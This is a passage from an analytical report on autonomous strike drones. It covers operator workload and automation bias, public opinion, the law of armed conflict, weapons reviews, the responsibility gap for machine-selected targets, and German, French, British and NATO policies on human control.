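Direct evidence on how many drones one person can supervise is patchy. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites field studies by Adams and others in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types, although the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. It also describes a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. These results show that one person can direct a large group, but not that the person could have judged a hundred targets.

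Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how changes in the number of drones affect operators in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. In two online studies with a total of 34 participants, people watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones in four colours. After one drone vanished, participants named its colour and rated their mental workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it compared with clips where the number stayed the same. After a small reduction, participants still felt the workload of the larger group.

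Spotting a missing dot is very different from judging a target, and 34 people is a small sample. If the finding holds for strikes, salvos would be a problem, because an operator who has had nothing to confirm for half an hour and then faces ten proposals within a minute experiences the kind of sudden jump that hurt performance.

### Remedies and how well they work

Software can be designed to make people think before they see its answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. It can impose a pause, for example, or show its advice only when the user asks for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI, though the task was to plan healthy meals. A drone operator's screen could show the object for three seconds without the software's rectangle and label, and ask the operator to name it. With eight proposals in two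 minutes, these pauses would take 24 seconds, a fifth of the time.

Holbrook's own results suggest that this remedy has a limit. His participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Forming a view first probably helps only if the picture is good enough to support one.

Confidence scores, which many designers would add, did not help people judge when to accept software's advice in the best available test. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. Only some participants saw the software's confidence scores, but all of them used two versions of the display, one of which gave much more information about how the software had reached its recommendation. The fuller display made people better at judging when to accept the advice.

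A plausible reason is that a score gives the user nothing to check, since it is another output of the same software. If the display marks a turret and a gun barrel, the operator can look for them in the picture. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get people to question and independently verify the software's output, but that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow. For example, a busy operator might trust a marked turret without checking that it is one.

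Requiring operators to state a reason for each confirmation is a similar idea, but its effect on strike decisions seems to be untested. Operators who choose a reason from a menu could soon be clicking the top entry every time, and typing a reason would take most of the 15 seconds. The requirement would still give investigators a record of what the operator believed, which may be a better argument for it than its effect on decisions.

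Limiting the number of drones per operator directly addresses the shortage of time, but no experiment provides a limit that an army could simply adopt. Hunt and colleagues stress that the limit varies so widely with the task and the interface that a universal figure is impractical. They suggest increasing the number gradually, which for strike drones could mean software that spaces out its proposals. Loitering munitions make this possible because they can wait in the air, though waiting uses battery power and sacrifices some surprise. Changes to the interface may also free some of the operator's attention. *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load* reports a benefit from signals to more than one sense in a civilian drone task.

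Training is the remedy with the most relevant evidence, because the cadets were at least future officers. They responded to how well the adviser had been tested, which suggests that soldiers would make good use of honest test results. Soldiers would have to refresh their knowledge of the software's weak spots after every update, and they may fail to do so at the worst time. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises the possibility that people under heavy workload stop tracking how well a system performs and fall back on their earlier impression of it. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test in a simulator.

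Good training is also of limited use if an army's procedures contradict it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders may require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, much as the Patriot crews' training did. An operator's excessive trust then comes from following orders rather than from a personal bias that a course could correct.

### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the newest European data. In January 2026 the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland and the United Kingdom, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Respondents in every country gave the lowest rating to a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Support was higher for non-lethal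 uses and fell as the software took over more of the decision.

People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive of its military use, followed by those who generally approved of military force. Moral objections to machines deciding over life and death mattered little except for the fully autonomous weapon. In Europe, support was higher among people who distrusted Russia and, unexpectedly, among those who saw greater risks in AI. The latter may have thought it dangerous for only the other side to have AI.

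A politician could fairly cite this survey as some support for keeping a human in the loop. Respondents chose between software that suggests attacks to people and software that destroys units without them. They were not asked about an operator who has 15 seconds and a poor picture, or whose link fails after confirming an attack. Those who approved of human involvement presumably imagined a person who actually makes the decision.

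Survey answers also depend on how error-prone people believe autonomous weapons are. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, and support was highest in China. An earlier American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, likewise found that attitudes depended on whether people thought autonomous weapons were more error-prone than weapons with a human operator. Part of the public's opposition could therefore soften or harden depending on how accurate the software proves compared with people.

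In older polls, answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an American experiment from 2015 in which support for autonomous weapons was 61% when the question presented them as protecting US soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when it presented them as offensive and no more effective. The review also describes a Japanese study from 2024 whose participants cared a great deal about civilian casualties but showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. American adults expressed much firmer views in a February 2026 poll of 1,976 people. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which is based on that poll, reports deep scepticism about military AI and a demand for human control.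 The Pentagon was then in open dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, which may have partly influenced the answers.

### Officers' views, and blame

Evidence on soldiers' opinions is mostly American. Kahn and colleagues summarise surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as showing that some military respondents trust AI in principle but hold conservative views on its proper use and oversight. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' own study fit that description. They were keener on AI than the young civilians, and more of them found it exciting. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by seven percentage points, while among the civilians those who agreed led by 27 points. The cadets' caution is encouraging because they may one day supervise such weapons, but it may not last through a year of working with software that is nearly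 always right. European drone crews may also think differently.

Researchers have paid less attention to blame than to public support for autonomous weapons. PRCP's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* describes an experiment in which researchers varied a weapon's autonomy and studied whom people blamed for civilian deaths. A European study could usefully also vary the operator's working conditions, since people might judge an operator who had a clear picture and a minute to study it more harshly than one watching eight screens.

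Psychologists have found that people generally blame a harmful failure to act less than a harmful action with the same outcome, as Kahn and colleagues note. An operator in the loop who confirms the wrong truck has acted, while one on the loop who doesn't press the abort button in time has only failed to act. If this finding carries over to drone strikes, moving operators from confirming targets to watching for mistakes would reduce both their control over who dies and the blame they face for the same deaths.

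## Who is responsible when an autonomous strike goes wrong

Before deciding who is responsible for a strike that went wrong, a court would have to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions assume that the attacker knows what he is shooting at. A commander who launches a drone that finds its own target has to apply them before anyone has seen that target.

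### What the commander must know before launch

In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, and each target the weapon then selects counts as a separate attack. Some treaty rules on landmines similarly apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. Lawyers disagree about when the attack begins, but if it began only when the drone's sensors found a truck, the law would require a human judgement at a moment when no human was involved.

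The commander therefore has to judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. The range of such changes depends mostly on the type of target, the area and the time.

Some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers and warships. Others become lawful targets only through the way an army uses them. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it does so. A tank will almost certainly still be a lawful target half an hour after the drone is launched, but a pickup may not be. In case of doubt, attackers must also presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian, and a confidence score of 0.83 for "truck" doesn't measure doubt about whether the truck is civilian. A drone set to attack utility trucks may hit similar trucks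 carrying fleeing civilians.

People are the hardest targets to judge because, to a sensor, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one who is about to aim it. The ICRC says an army that deployed large numbers of weapons unable to recognise when people are surrendering or wounded might even breach the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

The longer a drone searches, the more likely it is to attack a civilian vehicle by mistake. Suppose that 40 civilian lorries an hour pass through the search area and that the software mistakes one in a hundred for an army truck. If no real army truck turns up, a drone that searches for half an hour encounters 20 lorries and has an 18% chance of attacking one of them. Over two hours it encounters 80, and the chance rises to 55%. Enlarging the search area has a similar effect, since tripling the radius makes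 the area nine times as large.

The ICRC argues that launching a weapon against enemy troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or didn't know what else could trigger it. The commander therefore needs a rough count of the civilian traffic and the weapon's error rate in the local terrain, light and weather.

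Proportionality is hard to judge in advance, because the civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on where the drone finds its target. Destroying an army truck may be clearly proportionate on an empty road but clearly disproportionate at a market. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and several other states measure the military advantage over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common objective, such as a salvo against the radars of one air-defence system. Ten drones that each search for any truck have no common objective, so the commander can't use the military advantage from nine hits to justify excessive civilian harm from the tenth.

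The duty to take precautions may rule out the weapon altogether. The ICRC thinks the rules may oblige a commander to use a drone that lets an operator watch and abort the strike, perhaps one with a fibre-optic cable, if doing so is feasible. Neither a self-deactivation timer nor instructions given before launch is enough by itself to meet the duty.

The ICRC's reading is influential but doesn't bind states, which differ on what the existing rules require. Some military lawyers conclude that no current rule obliges a human to select the target. This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because a commander who leaves the selection to software still needs good grounds for expecting lawful strikes, and can hardly have them without limits on target type, area and time.

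### The weapons review

Much of what the commander needs to know should come from the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) is the most thorough recent account.

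The reviewers check whether a specific rule bans the weapon, as with chemical weapons, and then whether a general rule does, such as the ban on weapons that nobody can aim at a military target. They consider normal or expected use, not misuse. Because the treaty covers weapons that would be banned in "some" circumstances as well as in "all", they can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but poorly otherwise. The reviewers could turn those results into a checklist for commanders. For a strike drone, the checklist might exclude use after dusk or on roads with civilian lorries.

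A state that buys a weapon has to do its own legal review, so Germany can't rely on Helsing's or Ukraine's opinion that the HX-2 is lawful. It may also have to review more than the drone, because Article 36 covers both means and methods of warfare. Buchan counts software that recommends targets as a means and swarm attacks as a method. On this view, a review of a single HX-2 wouldn't cover ten of them under one operator, and the Altra software would need its own review.

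Article 36 lets each state decide who reviews its weapons. A standing committee or a single official can do it, though reviewing AI weapons requires technical knowledge that few lawyers have. States usually keep the results secret. Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

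Software complicates weapons reviews because it can change after approval. Buchan argues that a weapon becomes "new" again only after a material change, which reviewers have to judge case by case. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, and the ICRC says a new review is required whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets.

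The ICRC's test is probably the easier one to apply to a strike drone. New terrain maps for navigation would usually not need a review, but a retrained recognition model would. Lowering the detection threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 should also require a review, even though it changes only one number, because the drone would then attack vehicles it previously ignored. A function that lets the drone wait for smoke to clear and attack again should require one too.

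A full review of every such update could take longer than the enemy needs to change its jamming. Reviewers could save time by setting the test in advance, including a limit on how often the weapon may confuse similar vehicles, and approving any version that passes. That wouldn't work for a weapon that keeps learning during its mission, because its behaviour could change after the last test. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

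Even a good review establishes only whether an army can use the drone lawfully. It doesn't determine whether the army should buy the drone or whether the operator's screen is well designed, and it can't settle who should answer for a death that occurs when everybody has followed the conditions.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Philosophers were debating this question well before the current generation of drones. The best-known argument is in *Killer Robots*, by the Australian Robert Sparrow (2007). He imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The machine has made no mistake. It has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when the machine does it.

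1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and especially for the deaths of civilians.
2. Holding the programmers responsible would be unfair unless they were negligent.
3. Holding the commander responsible would be unfair, because his orders did not determine what the machine did.
4. Holding the machine responsible makes no sense.
5. So nobody can fairly be held responsible, and using such weapons is unethical.

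Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people when no one is answerable for it treats them "like vermin", and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical point that prosecutors can't deter war crimes if they can't find anyone to charge.

Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible. They may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. Or the machine may have learned from experience and done something they could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

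A commander who orders an autonomous strike can be compared to an officer who orders an artillery barrage and is responsible for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks it is unfair to hold the commander responsible once a machine really chooses its own targets.

The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it. Dismantling it or cutting its power would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. With the programmers, the commander and the machine ruled out, nobody is left to punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

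Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but don't understand enough to bear the blame, and whose commanders don't fully control them. He expects autonomous weapons to fall just as uneasily between a tool and a responsible person.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. He writes that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. An HX-2 that mistakes a lorry for an army truck does not act for reasons of its own, and is much closer to a stray shell than to the aircraft in his example. But two of his warnings apply to it. Enemy jamming and the growing speed of combat would push armies to give up human approval, and a person who approves a strike may depend on icons that a computer has drawn. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how much responsibility that person bears.

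### Replies to the argument

Some critics reject the idea that a machine can make decisions. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to credit a weapon with genuine decisions and then deny that it is responsible for them, and therefore finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. Child soldiers are a fair counterexample, since children make decisions for which we don't fully blame them. But the comparison only works if the machine has something like a child's mind. The critics seem to be right about recognition software, so responsibility has to lie with people, though which people is a separate question.

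The most natural person to hold responsible is the commander who chose to launch an unpredictable weapon. He didn't choose the target, but he chose the area, the hour and the drone, and could have kept it on the ground. This seems enough to make him morally responsible if he knew, or should have found out, how often the software goes wrong. The argument fails if the maker hid the error rate, or if the tests missed the condition that caused the error.

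Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, and that the court confirmed this narrow reading in the Germain Katanga case. A commander who accepts a small risk of killing civilians does not intend to kill them. Marta Bo, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has examined lower standards such as *dolus eventualis*, which requires only that a person foresee a harm and accept it. She concludes that even this standard might not be met in most cases where people and machines share the targeting, because the software changes what the people involved know.

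Command responsibility makes commanders liable when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Rethinking SLIC, a project on secondary liability for international crimes, points out that such liability needs an underlying crime. A drone can't commit one because it has no guilty mind. If the operator hasn't committed one either, the commander can't be liable on this basis.

Other lawyers would adapt the rules for people who use others to commit crimes. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* recommends the work of Neha Jain, who surveys such doctrines. They fit a commander who deliberately sends a drone to kill civilians, but he is already guilty under the ordinary rules. They are less useful for prosecuting a commander who was merely careless.

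*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders issue directives in advance for weapons that will be out of contact, so that an identifiable person remains accountable for what each weapon does. This prevents an army from claiming afterwards that nobody was in charge, but it doesn't supply the intent that a criminal court requires. Some philosophers go further and suggest that a senior official could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The victims' relatives would then know whom to hold responsible, though Sparrow could reply that the official is being punished for something he didn't control.

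A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the international rules on state responsibility, whatever a state's organs do, including its army, counts as the conduct of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with cyber commands, concludes that attributing an action to a state therefore doesn't depend on who or what carried it out. It also mentions the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal of "war torts", which would make states liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons when no individual has criminal intent.

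This is the strongest reply on compensation, and it gives the state a reason to test its weapons. It is weaker on deterrence, since taxpayers pay and the careless officer may lose nothing. Victims also usually depend on their own government to bring a claim. Additional Protocol I also obliges states to prevent and suppress violations, as researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote for the ICRC (2023). SIPRI's 2022 report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that hardly anyone disputes that humans must remain responsible, but that the policy debate has paid little attention to how this would work in practice.

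The makers remain, but Sparrow's treatment of programmers implies that a maker can pass responsibility to the buyer by printing a warning in the manual. This is reasonable if the warning is specific, because an army that reads "wrong vehicle in 4% of cases after loss of sight" can plan around it. A general statement that recognition may fail in difficult conditions doesn't help a commander judge the risk, and it should not protect the company. Holding makers liable works best for hidden defects and false claims, and worst for a known weakness that the customer accepted to get the drone sooner.

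### Dignity and sparing civilians

The UN's expert group has agreed on guiding principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force, according to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that isn't enough. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch in November 2026, the director of Stop Killer Robots warned that such weapons could "undermine human dignity". The objection is that someone killed because his outline matched a target profile dies without anyone considering whether he should. Even if the strike was lawful and a general took full responsibility for it, the way the decision was made would be wrong.

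The strongest objection to the dignity argument is that war has always involved killing people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who fires at a map square doesn't consider who is in it, yet most people don't think this makes artillery an affront to dignity. Sparrow accepts part of this objection. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody decides who dies. A defender of the dignity argument could likewise condemn some older weapons, but would then need to explain why firing a shell at a map square is acceptable.

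The objection is weaker where a human decision was possible and the army gave it up. It also matters how carefully the operator would have decided, since someone who approves ten marked targets in a minute hasn't considered anyone's life very seriously. The dignity argument may therefore count against a rushed confirmation almost as much as against none. It is more convincing for weapons that target people than for those that target empty launchers.

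Supporters of autonomous weapons counter that soldiers shoot civilians out of fear, anger, exhaustion or revenge, and that software has none of these. They add that a drone can take risks to get a better look, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it down. If machines made fewer mistakes than people, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths, and the victims' relatives might care little about the philosophical arguments. Sparrow mentioned in 2007 that some writers already considered smart weapons morally superior to dumb ones.

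This argument depends on facts that the published trials of the European drones don't establish. It also compares a machine with an unaided soldier, when an army could use the same software to assist the operator. Software that blocks a strike when it detects a child near the target would save lives without selecting any targets itself. This seems to me the strongest objection, because assisting the operator keeps most of the promised benefit and gives up only the speed and the independence from the communications link.

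Lower error rates may not mean fewer deaths. An army that carries out 100 strikes with a 4% error rate hits four wrong targets. If autonomy halves the error rate but makes strikes so cheap and easy that the army carries out 500, it hits ten wrong targets.

### A confirmed truck and the wrong vehicle

Suppose an operator in a European army confirms an army truck on a country road as a target. The picture is clear and the truck is a lawful target. The truck then passes behind some barns, and the operator's link to the drone breaks. When a farm lorry of similar size comes out on the other side, the drone mistakes it for the truck and strikes it, killing three civilians. The maker's tests had shown that the software picks the wrong vehicle in 4% of cases after losing sight of its target.

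Each party would answer in a different place and on different evidence.

| Who | Forum | Main proof |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Military discipline, national criminal court | The picture at confirmation, and when the link failed |
| Commander | National criminal court, or the ICC if national authorities fail to act | Orders, lost-link setting, and what he knew about errors and traffic |
| State | Talks between governments, or an international court that has jurisdiction | Who launched the drone, and which precautions the army took |
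| Reviewing authority | Internal inquiry, parliament | The version it reviewed, its tests and its conditions |
| Maker | Civil court or arbitration | Software version, test data, and what it told the buyer |

The operator has probably done nothing wrong. He meant to hit an army truck and had good reason to think he would. Automation bias is not relevant, because the target he accepted was the right one. A prosecutor might argue that he failed to stop the attack. The Asser Institute describes a similar case that Marta Bo has written about, in which a weapon set to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians instead and nobody stops it. But an operator can't be blamed for failing to stop an attack after the link to the drone is lost.

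If the link had lasted another five seconds and he had seen the lorry and done nothing, he would be at greater risk of prosecution, though the charge would depend on the court. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for an omission seems to fit only crimes defined by a result. The crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, so they could qualify. But the Rome Statute punishes the act of directing an attack against civilians, which is harder to commit by doing nothing.

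The commander had more choices. He could have set the drone to break off when it lost sight of the truck, or waited until the truck had left the farms behind. If he knew about the 4% and about the lorries, he may well have failed to take feasible precautions. A conviction at the ICC still looks very unlikely, because someone who expects the right result 96 times in 100 doesn't know that civilians will die. A national court could convict him if its law punishes reckless or negligent killing by soldiers in combat. Otherwise he faces at most a disciplinary penalty.

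A claimant can easily attribute the strike to the state, since its army launched the drone, but still has to show a breach. If the army took every feasible precaution and could not reasonably have expected the lorry to appear, the deaths may be a lawful accident, and the families can hope only for a voluntary payment. Sparrow allows for such accidents, but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. A drone that errs in 4% of cases like this one, within the limits everybody approved, is closer to that kind of weapon than a drone involved in a single freak accident.

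The reviewing authority should have asked what happens when two similar vehicles pass behind the same barn. If it tested this and forbade re-identification near civilian traffic, a commander who ignored that restriction is much easier to blame. If it reviewed an earlier version in which the drone would simply have missed, the state has probably breached Article 36 by fielding the update without a new review. Individual reviewers are unlikely to face a court, and if the review is secret, outsiders may never learn of the failure.

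The maker's legal position depends on what it told the army. If it disclosed the 4% error rate, it has a good defence. If it promised that the drone would find the same vehicle again, or sent an update that raised the error rate from 1% to 4% without saying so, the ministry could claim under the contract. The families could try to sue for negligence, but they would need test data that only the maker and the ministry hold.

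### The same deaths with nobody confirming the target

In a second version of this case, the link fails before the operator has confirmed anything, and the commander has authorised the drone to attack any army truck within two kilometres. The drone attacks the farm lorry and kills the same three people.

Under the ICRC's definition, the drone is now an autonomous weapon, and the commander had to assess every vehicle that might trigger it. If farm lorries regularly use those roads and the software is known to confuse them with army trucks, the launch itself may have been an indiscriminate attack. The case against the state is considerably stronger than in the first version because the claimant can point to the authorisation, the map and the traffic, rather than having to find fault with how the army handled a rare mix-up after a sound decision.

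The case against the commander is also stronger, but perhaps still not strong enough. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so an ICC prosecutor would have to treat the launch as an intentional attack on civilians. That might succeed if the roads were so full of civilian lorries that the commander knew the drone would almost certainly hit one. With only a few lorries an hour, it would probably fail, again for lack of intent. The operator, who only carried out the launch, bears even less responsibility, unless the order was so plainly unlawful that he should have refused it.

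Responsibility could depend largely on what the review approved. If reviewers approved the drone only for targets that an operator confirms, they did not approve an attack without confirmation, and the commander can't rely on their approval. If the drone was set to turn back unless an operator confirmed the target, but attacked anyway, the fault shifts towards the maker or whoever installed the software.

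More autonomy has therefore moved most of the responsibility in this case to the person who authorised the search, contrary to the usual fear that everybody will be able to blame the machine. But this holds only if investigators can establish that nobody confirmed the target. Without the confirmation log and the settings, the commander can claim that the operator approved a truck, and the operator can claim that the link had already failed. The army that employs them both holds this evidence.

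## Rules on human control in Europe and NATO

The German defence ministry (BMVg) has asked for records of this kind since 9 April 2026, when its current AI policy took effect. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) requires an AI system to keep an unalterable log of its inputs, outputs and every change to the system. In safety-critical uses, the log must cover every decision path without gaps. Such a log would make it hard for a commander and an operator to blame each other for the same deaths, but the ministry still has to get manufacturers to build the logging into their systems.

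The policy also calls for a clearly named person or system component to be responsible for each decision. Nobody can put a system component on trial, so if an army took this literally, its rules would allow Sparrow's responsibility gap. The ministry probably didn't intend this, because the policy elsewhere makes people responsible for using a weapon and for any breach of the law of armed conflict.

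### Germany: control without interaction

The policy applies to the ministry and the Bundeswehr. A department head approved it, so the ministry can presumably change it without a vote in parliament. The policy affects Helsing and Stark only through their contracts. The public text draws largely on a classified version, which may contain more specific rules.

The ministry's main idea about weapons is that human control differs from human interaction. People take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. Security.Table's *Edition 477*, a trade newsletter from May 2026, summed up the change as "moving away from 'human-in-the-loop'".

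Control consists instead of conditions that Germany shares with France. People have to:

- train for the weapon and understand how it works and what its surroundings do to it;
- be able to assess and monitor its reliability;
- set the rules for its use, and for each mission the goal, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- test it and review it legally;
- keep it within a chain of command, and take responsibility for using it.

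The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include confirming an individual target or being able to call off an attack. A commander who tells a drone to look for army trucks within two kilometres for half an hour fully meets the condition about missions. In another chapter, the ministry writes that humans keep control of critical decisions and that AI supports decisions without making them. That is hard to reconcile with a drone that picks its own truck, unless launching it is the only critical decision. Helsing's promise about "critical decisions" raises the same problem.

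Germany also takes part in efforts to regulate or outlaw lethal autonomous weapons, but the ministry defines these very narrowly. Under its definition, such a weapon is designed mainly to use lethal force against people alone, and it perceives its surroundings, assesses them, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it, all without any human influence or control. A drone designed to attack tanks falls outside this definition, even though tanks have crews. So does any drone whose recognition model stays fixed during flight, because it doesn't learn. An officer who chooses the search area arguably exercises some influence, which would also exclude the drone. It is hard to think of a weapon on sale that would meet the whole definition.

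### What the government told parliament

The German government (Bundesregierung) explained its position in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), its answer of 1 April to questions from the far-right AfD about AI, drones and loitering munitions. It distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons and supports an international ban on them. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control.

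An HX-2 that attacks a confirmed tank counts as a weapon under human control, but one that searches for any tank in an area somebody has marked might count too. The classification depends on how much a person has to do before the weapon stops being "fully" autonomous. Members of parliament had complained about this years earlier. A paper from the Deutscher Bundestag cites the government's wording of June 2022, which covered only weapons that had completely escaped human control, and objects that it leaves wide room for interpretation.

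Several of the April answers are thin:

- Who is responsible under international law if a software error leads to an attack on civilians? The government says that it can only judge concrete cases.
- Does the Bundeswehr require makers such as Helsing or Rheinmetall to disclose their source code? The government makes contractual provision for key technologies, which could mean full access or something much weaker.
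- How does Germany stop a software update abroad from turning a German product into a fully autonomous weapon? The government describes its export licences. It grants a licence before delivery, whereas the update comes afterwards.

In one answer, the government says it influences the training of AI software through its contracts. If it can do that, it can also use a contract to settle whether a drone attacks without confirmation.

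The German government went further in a later statement, which the Bundestag published on 16 November. It said an attack must stop immediately if an enemy soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, Berliner Zeitung's *Bundeswehr* reports. A drone without a link to its operator can't comply unless its software recognises the surrender, and no maker discussed here advertises this capability.

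### The Bundestag's own researchers disagree

Ten days earlier, the Bundestag's research service had finished *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), an opinion for a member of parliament. The researchers accept that lethal autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. But according to Berliner Zeitung, citing a report in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, they do not think it is enough for a soldier to define the target and launch the weapon, because it also matters whether someone can still intervene. Presse Augsburg's *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* adds that, in the researchers' view, the law allows attacks in which no one can intervene only to a very limited extent, for example in remote deserts or on the high seas.

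That is much stricter than the Franco-German list, under which limits set before launch can amount to control. The opinion is not binding and doesn't express the Bundestag's view. One objection to it is that artillery shells can't be recalled either, yet armies don't fire them only in deserts. A drone that flies its last 15 seconds alone towards a truck that somebody has just confirmed as a target is quite similar to a shell. The opinion is more convincing about a drone that searches alone for half an hour, because civilians have time to arrive and nobody has looked at the target.

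According to Newstream's *Němci nasadí zbraně s AI a vyčkávací municí*, the ministry told the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that the German forces don't use fully autonomous weapons and that humans decide on the use of weapons. Deciding to use a drone could again mean deciding to launch it.

### Britain's directive and France's two categories

Britain's main text is a Joint Service Publication (JSP) from the UK Ministry of Defence, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024). In the cover note, the ministry calls it essential to adopt AI "at pace" and equally important to assure Parliament and the public that it does so safely. The directive covers all military AI, from a drone's target recognition to a program that orders spare parts.

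JSP 936 binds the ministry rather than private firms. AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarises its demands in the entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* as compliance with the law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human centricity requires the ministry to consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life, not to put a person in charge of each strike.

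The British standard for weapons is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education. The ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight could mean that one operator watches ten drones and can stop any of them, and involvement could mean less than that. Neither standard requires a person to be involved at any particular step of a strike.

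France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, which its officials call SALA, but accepts lethal weapons with some autonomy, or SALIA. According to a 2021 opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee, a SALA could change its own operating rules and leave the framework its commanders had set, whereas a SALIA stays within that framework. A drone that hunts for army trucks in an area marked by an officer would probably count as a SALIA because it stays within its framework, even though nobody confirms the target. France and Germany therefore reach roughly the same position through different reasoning.

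Both governments have also committed politically, through the Paris Declaration of 11 February 2025, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" within a responsible chain of command. The declaration is not a treaty, so no court can apply it as law. Their joint list sets out what they take "human judgement and control" to mean.

### NATO's principles and the American directive

The German government treats NATO's principles of responsible use of AI as guidance for all allies. The German defence ministry (BMVg) lists them as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, and bias mitigation. Its summary leaves out NATO's sixth principle, governability, which is the closest of them to a rule on human control. Governability covers appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in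 an unintended way.

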